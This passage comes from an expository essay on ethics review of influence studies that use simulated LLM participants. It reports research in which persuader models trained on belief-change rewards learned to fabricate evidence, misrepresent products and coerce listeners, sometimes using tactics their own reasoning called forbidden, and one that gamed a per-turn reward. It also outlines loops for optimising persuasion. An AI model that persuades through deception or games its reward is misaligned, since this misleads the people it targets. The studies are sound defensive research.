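# Research ethics oversight of influence studies that use simulated participants

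## Simulated participants and the purpose of ethics review

Universities, hospitals and public funders use research ethics review to check studies of people before the studies begin. A committee reads the plan, weighs the risks to participants, and can ask for changes or refuse permission. For most of the system's history, researchers had to show a message to people to learn how people react to it, so these studies had participants for the committee to protect.

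Researchers, companies and political campaigns can now test a message on AI systems that answer as people might, keep the wording that works best, and only then take it to the public. An influence study, which tests ways of changing what people believe or do, can therefore go from first idea to finished technique without any human participants, and may never come before an ethics committee.

### Ways of simulating a participant

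A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. It writes a reply to an input called the prompt. A simulated participant is an AI system, usually a language model with a persona, that answers in place of a human research participant. Simulated participants are also called surrogates, silicon subjects or "sims".

The simplest method is the persona prompt. The researcher describes a person ("You are a 40-year old Hispanic man"), adds whatever a human participant would have seen, and asks for an answer. Repeating this with different descriptions produces a whole sample. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) describes a study in which researchers told two OpenAI models to play adults from the United States or South Korea and then measured their personality traits. GPT-4 reproduced the known differences between the two countries,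 but the older GPT-3.5 did not. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that answers shift with the phrasing of the prompt and even with the order of the answer options.

A second method changes the model itself. Commercial language models are trained to be helpful assistants, which makes them more agreeable and trusting than most people. Researchers can correct for some of this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on data from 160 psychology experiments. *OdysSim* (2026), a more recent project of this type, trains models on many public datasets of human behaviour. Simulated participants made this way still depend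 indirectly on real people. For the *OdysSim* datasets that came from human participants, the developers relied on the ethics approvals and consent terms of the original studies.

The third method is to build a digital twin, a simulated participant based on data about one real person. Park and colleagues, whose work Anthis and colleagues summarise, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They placed each transcript in the prompt before the study questions so that the model would answer as that person. Technically this is a persona prompt with a very long persona, but the model's answers are supposed to match those of a living person.

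*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more strictly, to mean a model of one person's thinking that keeps updating as new data arrive, and treats a one-off snapshot as a borderline case. In its leading example, which is hypothetical, a mental-health clinic builds a twin of a patient named Diego from therapy transcripts, sleep data and phone use. Before changing his treatment, his therapist uses the twin to test whether a direct message about avoidance would motivate or shame him, and whether bringing in his family would help. The paper describes the clinic as "experimenting on a model of Diego before acting on Diego himself." Diego never uses the system.

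Diego at least has a relationship with the people running the simulation, and they hold his records. Holding those records may be enough to bring this kind of research under the rules on private information. There is no such basis for oversight when a persona prompt describes a 40-year-old man who does not exist.

### Why researchers use them

Anthis and colleagues make the fullest case for simulated participants. Human data are expensive and slow to collect, volunteers differ from people who do not volunteer, and much of social science relies on samples from rich Western countries. Anthis and colleagues estimate that in 2024 a researcher could simulate the data of a typical experiment for tens of dollars, and many in-depth interview studies for less than a thousand. *MetaPersona* (2026) reports building personas for under 50 cents per task, whatever the size of the population, though running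 the simulation usually costs more than making the personas.

For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploration, where a wrong answer does little damage because a human study comes afterwards. They hope for broader uses later, including studies that nobody could run on people, such as a trial of a large government policy.

Simulated participants also appeal to researchers because they avoid risk to people. A suicide study, for example, could provoke suicidal thoughts in human participants. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that replace human participants with language models or propose to. According to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?*, they found four recurring reasons for doing so, which were speed, cost, more diverse samples and avoiding risk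 to participants. They concluded that the practice conflicts with the purpose of involving people in research, which is to represent and understand them. Anthis and colleagues respond that hardly anyone proposes replacing human participants entirely.

The advocates are right that nobody is harmed when a language model answers questions about suicide. (Anthis and colleagues wonder whether humanlike AI systems might one day need ethics review for their own sake, but that is a separate problem.) But their argument covers only the period of the study. An influence study produces a way of influencing people, and somebody may want to use it afterwards. Anthis and colleagues warn in their impact statement that simulations could help to "train manipulative bots", and MetaPersona's developers acknowledge that realistic synthetic audiences could be used to optimise persuasive messages.

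### Persuasion and manipulation

How concerning this is depends on the kind of influence. Persuasion, in the broad sense used here, means changing beliefs or behaviour through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. It includes what both a doctor explaining a trial result and a con artist do. Manipulation is the unfair kind, which works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement.

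Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which uses threats or force, but they disagree about what distinguishes it from the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts the main accounts into three families, each of which has counterexamples.

| Account of manipulation | A case that fits | Where it runs into trouble |
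|---|---|---|
| It bypasses reason | Subliminal advertising, if it worked as advertised | Nagging and guilt trips happen in plain view, and the target still deliberates |
| It tricks people into a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind | Iago feeding Othello's jealousy | Peer pressure and emotional blackmail need no trick |
| It applies pressure that falls short of coercion | Threatening to sulk | Pure misdirection involves no pressure |

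Widening the first account to cover every non-rational influence makes it too broad, because a frightening picture on a cigarette packet would then be manipulation, and perhaps so would dressing up for a job interview. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure does not explain what the two have in common. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has given up on a strict definition and holds that there are clear cases at each end and no boundary in the middle.

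Much of what an influence study might test falls in that middle. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Both statements are true, and people disagree about whether a surgeon who deliberately picks the first is manipulating the patient.

Automation makes manipulation harder to identify because some accounts require intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes an algorithm that tries many kinds of content and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. The content it keeps may well include things we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them, but nobody did. Michael Klenk's account avoids this problem by treating influence as manipulative when whoever exerts it is careless about whether it shows people any real reasons. Using a search that scores messages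 only by their effect on simulated participants seems to fit that description.

Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the particular feature of the influence that draws the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. This seems more practical for a committee than waiting for an agreed definition, which will take a long time.

### Where ethics review came from

Modern codes of research ethics began in 1947, when American judges at Nuremberg set out ten principles in their judgment on German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The first principle of *The Nuremberg Code* makes the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential" and rules out consent obtained by force, fraud or deceit.

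The American system owes more to a scandal at home. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of poor black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, and left them untreated long after an effective treatment became generally available. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which set up a national commission to identify ethical principles for research on people. In April 1979 the commission published *The Belmont Report*, which sets out three principles and a practical requirement drawn from each.

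- Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and protecting those who are less able to. The requirement is informed consent.
- Beneficence means doing no harm, and making the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as one can. The requirement is a systematic assessment of risks and benefits.
- Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The requirement is fair selection of subjects, so that researchers do not turn to the poor or the confined because they are easy to reach.

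An ethics board is the committee that applies such principles to a particular study before it starts. In the United States it is called an institutional review board, or IRB, and in most other countries a research ethics committee. Members ask what participants will be told beforehand and whether they can withdraw. If the study involves deception, they ask whether it is necessary and how the researchers will explain it afterwards. They also ask whether the risks are as low as the research allows and whether the likely benefits justify the remaining risks. Whether an American study must go to a board depends largely on the Common Rule, a federal regulation with its own definition of a human subject.

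All of this assumes that the people at risk are the people in the study, as they were in the experiments tried at Nuremberg and in the Tuskegee study. The Belmont Report describes risk assessment as a way for a review committee to decide whether "the risks that will be presented to subjects" are justified. The commission wrote that research can also affect families and society at large, but it expected effects on the immediate subject to "carry special weight". It wrote that "members of the larger society" ought to recognise the long-term risks of new medical and social procedures, but did not assign that job to the review committee. In a footnote, it declined to make any policy on social experimentation and left the problem to a successor body.

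The 1979 Belmont Report advises reviewers to reduce risk by determining whether a study needs human subjects at all. The commission plainly wanted to spare people unnecessary experiments and could not have had language models in mind. Read literally, though, its advice makes a simulated influence study close to ideal, because there are no human subjects to put at risk.

Replacing human participants with simulated ones also removes a little indirect protection for later audiences. When researchers test a persuasive technique on people, the participants are the first to encounter it, so a board that asks how it will affect them learns something about how it might affect others. This is an inference about how review works in practice, and no code lists it as a purpose.

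### Dual use

Scientists in other fields have long worried about how their results might be used after a study ends. Dual use is the potential of a technology to bring large social benefits and also to do harm, and the classic cases come from nuclear physics and the life sciences. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, apply the idea to simulated people. A model of the crowd at a large event can help planners design an evacuation, but it can also show an attacker where to do the most damage. Such simulations, they add, could also optimise manipulation across a whole society. *OdysSim* likewise lists tailored manipulative dialogue among its possible misuses. Dual-use research of concern is a narrower term for legitimate research whose results could be directly misused to cause serious and widespread harm. Governments have written policies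 for it, mostly with dangerous pathogens in mind.

### The question

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tested a language model's attempts to persuade real people and also built a simulated target for persuasion. The review board at the researchers' institution approved the human study. Participants gave consent, could stop at any time, and learned afterwards that they had been talking to a language model. These safeguards applied only to the human part of the project. A paper on a project with no human participants can reasonably mark ethics approval "not applicable", as *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026), a paper about AI agents, did on a conference checklist.

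Suppose a team develops a technique for changing people's beliefs or choices and tests it only on simulated participants. The research puts no human participants at risk because it has none. Later, the same team, or someone who has read the paper or bought the product, uses the technique on real people. These people never agreed to be in a study and may not know that anyone is trying to influence them. How much the technique could harm them depends partly on transfer, the degree to which results from simulated participants also hold for real ones. Does anyone have the duty, or even the authority, to consider these people before the technique is used on them, and if not, who should?

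## How influence techniques are developed on simulated people

Considering these later targets in advance requires knowing how researchers develop the technique. Most published projects follow the same process. Researchers build a simulated audience and have a persuader model, the AI system they are testing or training, send it messages. They measure how far each simulated listener's belief or choice has moved. They keep the messages that worked, or train the persuader to write more like them, and repeat the cycle, often thousands of times. They then test the result on people, put it to use, or just publish it, though several of the projects below never reach a test on people.

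### What the loop maximises

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, write the goal down in its simplest form. A listener begins with a belief b₀, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely some claim seems, and finishes the conversation with a belief b₁. The persuader's score is the difference. Averaged over many listeners and conversations, the objective is

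J = E[b₁ − b₀]

where E stands for the expected, or average, value.

In an invented example, a campaign wants support for a charge on driving into a city centre and has three draft messages. Message A gives pollution figures, B tells a bus driver's story, and C cites a study that does not exist. The campaign shows each message to four simulated residents and resets them between messages so that they always start from the same belief.

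| Simulated resident | Before | After A | After B | After C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Commuter | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Student | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Pensioner | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Average shift | | +0.075 | +0.10 | +0.15 |

Message C scores highest. If the campaign can send different messages to different people, it can raise the average shift to 0.175 by sending C to the shopkeeper and the commuter and B to the other two. Dropping the false message would lower that to about 0.14, and the campaign has no reason to drop it under this formula, which has no term for truth.

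Researchers sometimes measure belief without asking simulated participants for a number. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), a project on charity appeals, a language model rates a simulated donor's intention to give after every turn. Other projects count simulated purchases, votes or agreements. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) is a standard test designed to evaluate persuader models on simulated listeners with individual personas.

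### Building the audience

The persuader will learn techniques that work on the simulated listener, so those techniques depend heavily on how that listener changes its mind. A persona prompt describes who the listener is but doesn't specify how it changes its mind.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) directly specifies the rule by which the listener revises its beliefs. It starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 10% chance that the defendant is guilty, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hears evidence that is nine times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. The odds become even, so the juror should now think there is a 50% chance of guilt. Real people often react too much or too little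 to evidence. Grether's model, from economics, allows for this by raising the weight of the evidence to some power. A juror who gives the evidence the square root of its proper weight multiplies the odds by three instead of nine and ends at 25%. Other rules pull the listener part of the way back towards a reference belief, such as the one it started with.

Large language models could follow these rules from a prompt, while small ones needed training. Cheng and colleagues trained small persuaders against a mixture of listeners that followed these rules. These persuaders shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than persuaders trained only against Bayesian listeners. The research is meant to improve simulations for both evaluation and training, and the more varied audience that makes a better test also produced a stronger persuader.

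*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* represents each simulated listener's beliefs as a small network. For example, the belief that short-form feeds reduce attention span might support the claim that social media are making people stupid. At each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into separate arguments and identifies the beliefs each one relates to. A fixed formula then raises or lowers the probability of those beliefs, with larger changes when the argument's style suits the listener. These changes pass through the network to the main claim, and a language model then writes the listener's reply. Researchers can read the listener's belief from the network instead of asking the listener.

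The networks' beliefs, links and probabilities came from language models rather than human data. The human participants served as a comparison. The main persuasion experiment had 171 participants, and another 84 also answered questions about related beliefs. A language model rated the simulator's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and about 64 for those with ordinary prompted listeners. However, when the researchers replayed individual people's conversations, the simulator's error was only slightly smaller than that of the prompted listeners (0.143 against 0.145), and the researchers treat this as a pilot result.

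The researchers' more striking finding is about prompted listeners, which most projects use. They tested six persuaders, including a deliberately useless one that only repeated that the claim was true, or false. It came first against one type of prompted listener and second against another, but last against the belief network. A team that optimised against the wrong listener could conclude that repetition is the best technique. The researchers offer their system for measurement and evaluation, and say that anyone using it to optimise persuasion should add safeguards.

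### Piloting a study that people will later take

The most modest use of a simulated audience is to find mistakes in a study before recruiting anyone. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this. A researcher submits a draft study, including the questions and any material that participants will see. The tool creates 50 personas with biographies, and a language model takes the study as each of them, writing out its reasoning before every answer. The tool then searches the reasoning for signs that a question means different things to different people. The researcher decides which criticisms to accept, the tool revises the draft, and the process can start again.

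One example is a survey question about how far people trust scientists. A scientist who answers it is rating their own group, while someone who thinks science has become politicised is answering a question about politics. Both might choose the same point on the scale, and researchers could not tell from the answers alone that the two had understood the question differently.

This use requires less of the simulation than the others do. Hazra and colleagues argue that a question with four incompatible readings is a bad question, no matter who came up with the readings. Twelve researchers tried the tool on their own designs and found it useful. Its criticisms often matched problems that they had otherwise found only through human pilots or interviews. Hazra and colleagues say explicitly that they do not want to replace human studies.

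Piloting is also the easiest use for an ethics board to accept, because people will still take the finished study and the board can read the plan first. However, the board sees only the version kept after piloting. Hazra and colleagues distinguish their approach from pilots that use simulated answers to predict a study's results. When the study tests a persuasive message, that prediction is an estimate of how well the message works, and a researcher who rewrites the message to raise the estimate has moved from piloting to selecting messages.

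### Selecting messages

In message selection, the simulated audience ranks candidate messages, as in the driving charge example, and the persuader does not change. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) applies this method to messages that encourage people to quit smoking. Each digital twin combines a participant's background details with up to seven messages the participant has already rated. A language model then predicts how that person would rate a new message.

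*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) does much the same for marketing, using digital twins that judge product claims, mailers and video commercials. A basic version of each twin contains only demographic details. The full version adds an interview transcript and the participant's scores on psychological scales.

A more elaborate simulated audience does not necessarily choose better. In a comparison by Maiorano, cited in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), a panel of ten personas ranked headlines from the website Upworthy worse than a single prompt about a generic reader did. Still, this kind of selection needs no training and little technical skill, so most people will probably use this form of the loop.

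Selection can also rely on real people, which changes the ethical position. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers trained a reward model to score possible replies and pick out the persuasive ones. One version used study participants' attitudes, their written explanations and nine facts about their background and politics.

### Training a persuader

Reinforcement learning changes the persuading model itself. The model attempts the same conversation several times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the higher-scoring attempts. Nobody has to write good answers in advance, but the method needs a large number of conversations, so simulated listeners suit it well.

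A single score at the end of a conversation reveals little about which remark helped, so *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scores every turn. The simulated listeners have hidden psychological profiles, such as a firm conviction or a resistance to any hint of pressure. They are instructed to become more resistant under repeated pressure and to lose trust more easily than they gain it. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to convince a senior doctor to give up a sepsis protocol that the doctor helped to pioneer. The persuader can see the situation but not the reasons for the doctor's resistance.

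After each reply, the system makes a temporary copy of the conversation and puts three yes-or-no questions to the simulated listener. They ask whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal. For each question the system subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes". The average, B, lies between −1 and 1, and the reward for turn t is

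(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

If the listener's belief, B, goes from −0.8 to −0.2 and then to 0.4, the persuader receives a reward of 0.3 for each turn. The total, 0.6, is half the difference between the first belief and the last. The objective is the same as before, but the reward is now given after each turn. A further reward at the end depends on the listener's decision, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for a refusal, and on another model's rating of the persuader's strategy.

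| Persuader, tested on 120 scenarios | Full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Trained with rewards for each turn and for the outcome | 52.5% |
| Trained with outcome rewards only | 35.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without this training | 25.8% |
| Trained with turn rewards only | 19.2% |

In the last row, the persuader trained with only turn rewards made listeners more receptive but often failed to get a decision. This is a small example of a model learning to score well on the measure instead of achieving the goal.

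Liu and colleagues also tested their best persuader on two listeners it had not trained with. On 60 of the scenarios, it won full acceptance 75% of the time from GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% from Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 52% from the model it had trained with. So it had learned more than the quirks of a single model. However, they did not test it on people, and the three listeners, all language models, may well share weaknesses that people do not have.

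The trained persuader also asked about the listener's concerns in roughly 80% of its opening turns. Liu and colleagues present this as a structure that emerged from training, but the prompt that all the persuaders shared already included advice to ask before arguing. Training seems to have strengthened the habit rather than created it.

This project aims to build better persuaders for settings such as counselling and public health, not to study defence or measurement. Its reward has no term for honesty. Liu and colleagues point out that a question about whether the listener feels pressured could be added to the reward's three questions, with a negative sign, but their experiments do not include one, and they leave ethical constraints to future work. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) has a similar aim in charity fundraising.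 Its reward accounts for simulated donors who agree and then change their minds, which reduced the number who backed out. It also leaves trials with real users for later.

### Deceptive tactics that nobody asked for

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied how competing for an audience affects language models' honesty. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated personas chose between two versions of each message, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the winning versions. This method is simpler than reinforcement learning but also rewards messages that the audience prefers.

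El and Zou tested two models for five kinds of misconduct, such as misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation. Misconduct increased after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and misconduct type, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One pitch for a watch case described it as soft silicone, a material that the product description did not mention. Some of the percentage increases are large because the starting rates were low. The largest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, took one model from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, while disinformation in the other model's posts fell. The researchers also tested one model's sales pitches on human participants, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

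Wei and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and Princeton, studied the problem more closely using a set of historical trials that Cheng and colleagues prepared. The trials took place at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The persuader plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. A simulated juror gives a probability of guilt after each of three rounds. Because the list is fixed, the researchers can check the prosecutor's claims against it and count the fabricated ones, which is much harder in an open-ended debate.

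The researchers trained two small versions of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing. Apart from a small bonus for using the right format, the only reward was the change in the juror's belief. Some jurors started at 50% belief and the "stubborn" ones at 10%.

Training made both models more persuasive. With stubborn jurors, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Wei and colleagues class 11 of the 42 strategies on their list as misaligned, meaning that they either distort the facts or coerce the listener. After training, the number of distinct misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%, and the number of fabrications more than quadrupled. Against stubborn jurors, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also fabricated more when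 the researchers moved them, without further training, to selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

The instruction to be honest had little effect on the prosecutor because the reward depended only on what the juror believed. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations and found that the strategies most strongly associated with a large shift in belief included false information, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe, as well as ordinary logical argument. The models could have improved honestly, but the reward did not favour honest methods, and training reinforces whatever high-scoring behaviour a model happens to find. Inventing evidence may be an easier strategy to find, since a case contains only so much real evidence. False information was more common when jurors were harder to persuade, appearing by the end of training in 73% of games with neutral jurors and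 nearly all games with stubborn ones.

The researchers showed the models claims they had fabricated and asked whether the claims were true. The models accepted the same false claims more often as training progressed, and they did worse still when they had to answer as a prosecutor. Some of the fabrication therefore looks more like a failure to recognise falsehood than like lying.

The simulated juror's instructions stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, which gave fabrication an advantage it might not have with a suspicious person. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a persuader will learn through training to exploit a weakness in its audience, but much weaker evidence that people have the same weakness.

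An ethics board reviewing the plan for this study would see old court records, a juror that is a language model, an honest prosecutor and a reward for changing beliefs. The plan would not mention the deceptive tactics, because nobody had chosen them and they emerged only during training. Psychologists who deceive participants, by contrast, normally describe and justify the deception in the plan. After the work of El and Zou and of Wei and colleagues, a board could reasonably expect some deception from any project with a reward like this, but it would have to examine the trained model's output to learn which tactics the model had learned.

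### Attempts to prevent deception

The study by Wei and colleagues is mainly defensive, and they tested several remedies. The simplest was a prompt that defined all the permitted and forbidden strategies. Before training began, it reduced misaligned strategies by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger. Fine-tuning on examples of clean persuasion brought bigger reductions, up to 45.1%. These gains shrank once training for belief change began. In some cases a model wrote in its reasoning that a strategy was forbidden but still used it in its argument.

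Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that another language model detected:

reward = b₁ − b₀ − 0.3 × (number of misaligned strategies)

Under the penalty, an argument that shifts belief by 0.8 but uses two misaligned strategies scores 0.2, which is worse than an honest argument that shifts belief by 0.3. With this penalty and the detailed prompt, misaligned strategies fell by 56.7% in the smaller model and 55.3% in the larger. When the models had also learned from clean examples by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, the reductions were 72.1% and 60.5%. Persuasiveness still improved, by 31.0% and 48.5%, but much less than without the penalty. Most of the reduction was in coercion, and distortion was harder to remove.

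The researchers also taught the models to recognise fabricated claims. The models became almost perfect at this but still used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

A penalty can only discourage tactics that are on the list and that the detector detects. The detector seems fairly reliable, since human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts in a sample of 30 conversations. The list is more open to dispute, because it classes appeals to fear and guilt, artificial time pressure and unconscious priming as acceptable. A persuader could avoid every penalty and still be manipulative by some of the philosophical accounts, particularly those that focus on pressure or on bypassing reason.

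Research with a defensive purpose uses much the same method. To study how training corrupts a persuader, El and Zou had to train one, and so did Wei and colleagues. Both teams used much the same training loop as Liu and colleagues, who used it to build a better persuader. El and Zou released their simulated audiences, and Wei and colleagues released their code. The penalty is a single setting in that code, and anyone who reuses the code can set the penalty to zero.

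## How far results on simulated people hold for real people

The risk that the methods just described pose to later targets depends on how well results on simulated people transfer to real people. Some tests of transfer compare answers, to see whether a simulated participant says what a person would say. Others compare effects, meaning the difference a message makes, which researchers measure by comparing people who saw it with similar people who did not. Effects matter more for an influence study, and a simulation can get the answers roughly right while getting the effects badly wrong.

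### From early replications to large tests

Two early papers established ways to compare simulated participants with real people. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, detailed backstories and compared its answers with human surveys. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had models play the participants in classic economics and psychology experiments. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), they found both successful replications and systematic distortions. For example, some models gave the right answer when asked to guess at obscure facts as ordinary people would. This is a problem for research on influence because simulated participants that know too much may resist a falsehood that would fool real people.

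Cui, Li and Zhou later simulated 156 psychology and management experiments. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where an effect depends on another factor, such as who receives the message. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) report in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that, in the same project, the simulation found a significant effect in up to 83% of cases where the human study had found none, depending on the model. A model that reached both 81% and 83% would report an effect about as often when people showed none as when they showed one.

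In a larger test, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in all, and had GPT-4 predict how people would answer with and without each message. Anthis and colleagues report that in a 2024 version of the study, predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. But correlations were low for field experiments, which take place in everyday settings, and for differences in effect between demographic groups. So a campaign could probably use such predictions to choose its best message, but it would learn much less about which message suits which voters.

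Highly correlated predictions can also be far off in size, and GPT-4 usually overestimated the effects. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed 156 effects from the same collection. They counted a prediction as a match if a statistical test could rule out an error of more than 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). GPT-4 matched 58 effects. But many of the human effects were small, so predicting no effect every time would have matched 72, including 42 of the 58 that GPT-4 matched.

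GPT-4's predictions did contain information about which messages work, although its total number of matches did not show this. In the other 16 matches, GPT-4 agreed with the human result and the forecast of no effect did not. A simulator that ignored the messages but had the same random noise as GPT-4 would produce only 1.58 such cases on average.

Newer models can instead underestimate effects. Shao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate two experiments in which participants learned how many others support action on climate change. The simulated participants' beliefs about what other people think shifted by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 in the human data. A researcher with only the simulation would have concluded that the message had almost no effect.

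### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Teams that develop a new message have no measured effect on real people to compare their simulation with, so they usually check whether the simulated answers look realistic. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this check is reliable. They used an experiment on climate attitudes with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 kinds of message, and had three small commercial models answer as each participant.

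The models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regression models fitted to human data, with average errors of about 25 points on a 100-point scale. They predicted effects much less accurately than the regressions, missing by about 9 points compared with a little over 4. Across countries, the correlation between errors in the answers and errors in the effects was only 0.10.

The choice of prompt made a large difference. A prompt that showed the model examples of how similar people had answered produced the most realistic answers in all three models, so a sensible analyst would have picked it. But it made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For climate-friendly action, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt, which asked the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their behaviour, made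 the predicted effects more accurate in eight of nine comparisons, but an analyst who looked only at realism would not have reliably chosen it. Two careful teams could therefore simulate the same message on the same population and reach very different conclusions without either acting improperly.

Behaviour was the hardest thing to predict. Among the human participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with climate-friendly action (0.11). Among participants simulated by GPT-4o mini, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values, so their actions matched their beliefs far more closely than real people's did. Li and Ji also rewrote three of the messages to remove or reverse their persuasive force. The simulated attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but the simulated actions followed no consistent pattern. Testing a persuasion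 technique on simulated voters may therefore help predict what real voters will believe, but may be of little use for predicting whether they will vote.

Repeating a simulation does little to show whether its results hold for real people. Jahn and colleagues ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves and generated 21 simulated versions of it. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on a research centre's blog, reports that the simulated samples matched one another well but matched the human responses less closely (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026).

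### Predicting one person

Digital twins would need to be accurate to be useful for personalising influence. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of their accuracy in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies. They compared the 1,784 people who took part with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a certain article.

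In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale. The correlation shows how well the model predicted differences between people.

| Information the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
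| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy. They did help the model rank people, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2, roughly the same as between height and intelligence. Even when estimating the whole group's average answer, the twins were only about as accurate as a survey of ten people. Changing the underlying model, for example to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the results overall.

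Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The twins varied too little and stayed close to the answers of the model with no persona. Where they did vary, they relied heavily on demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate. They trusted people and technology more than the participants did, and they were too rational and well informed. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report (Smith, 2026), found similar stereotyping in simulated survey samples. These samples exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

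People tend to keep a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The digital twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. They had probably reproduced the published finding from their training data, which helps explain why earlier tests looked better. Success with famous experiments is therefore poor evidence that the twins can predict how real people will respond to a new persuasive technique.

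Better data may reduce the five distortions. In a revised version of their paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park and colleagues checked for them in twins built from two-hour interviews. These twins agreed with the participants more than with the underlying model, unlike those in the study by Peng and colleagues. If this difference holds up on new tasks, the most accurate twins will be those built from the most intimate records.

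### When the simulated person changes with the message

The errors described above might shrink as models improve, but Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, identify a problem with the experiment itself that better models may not solve.

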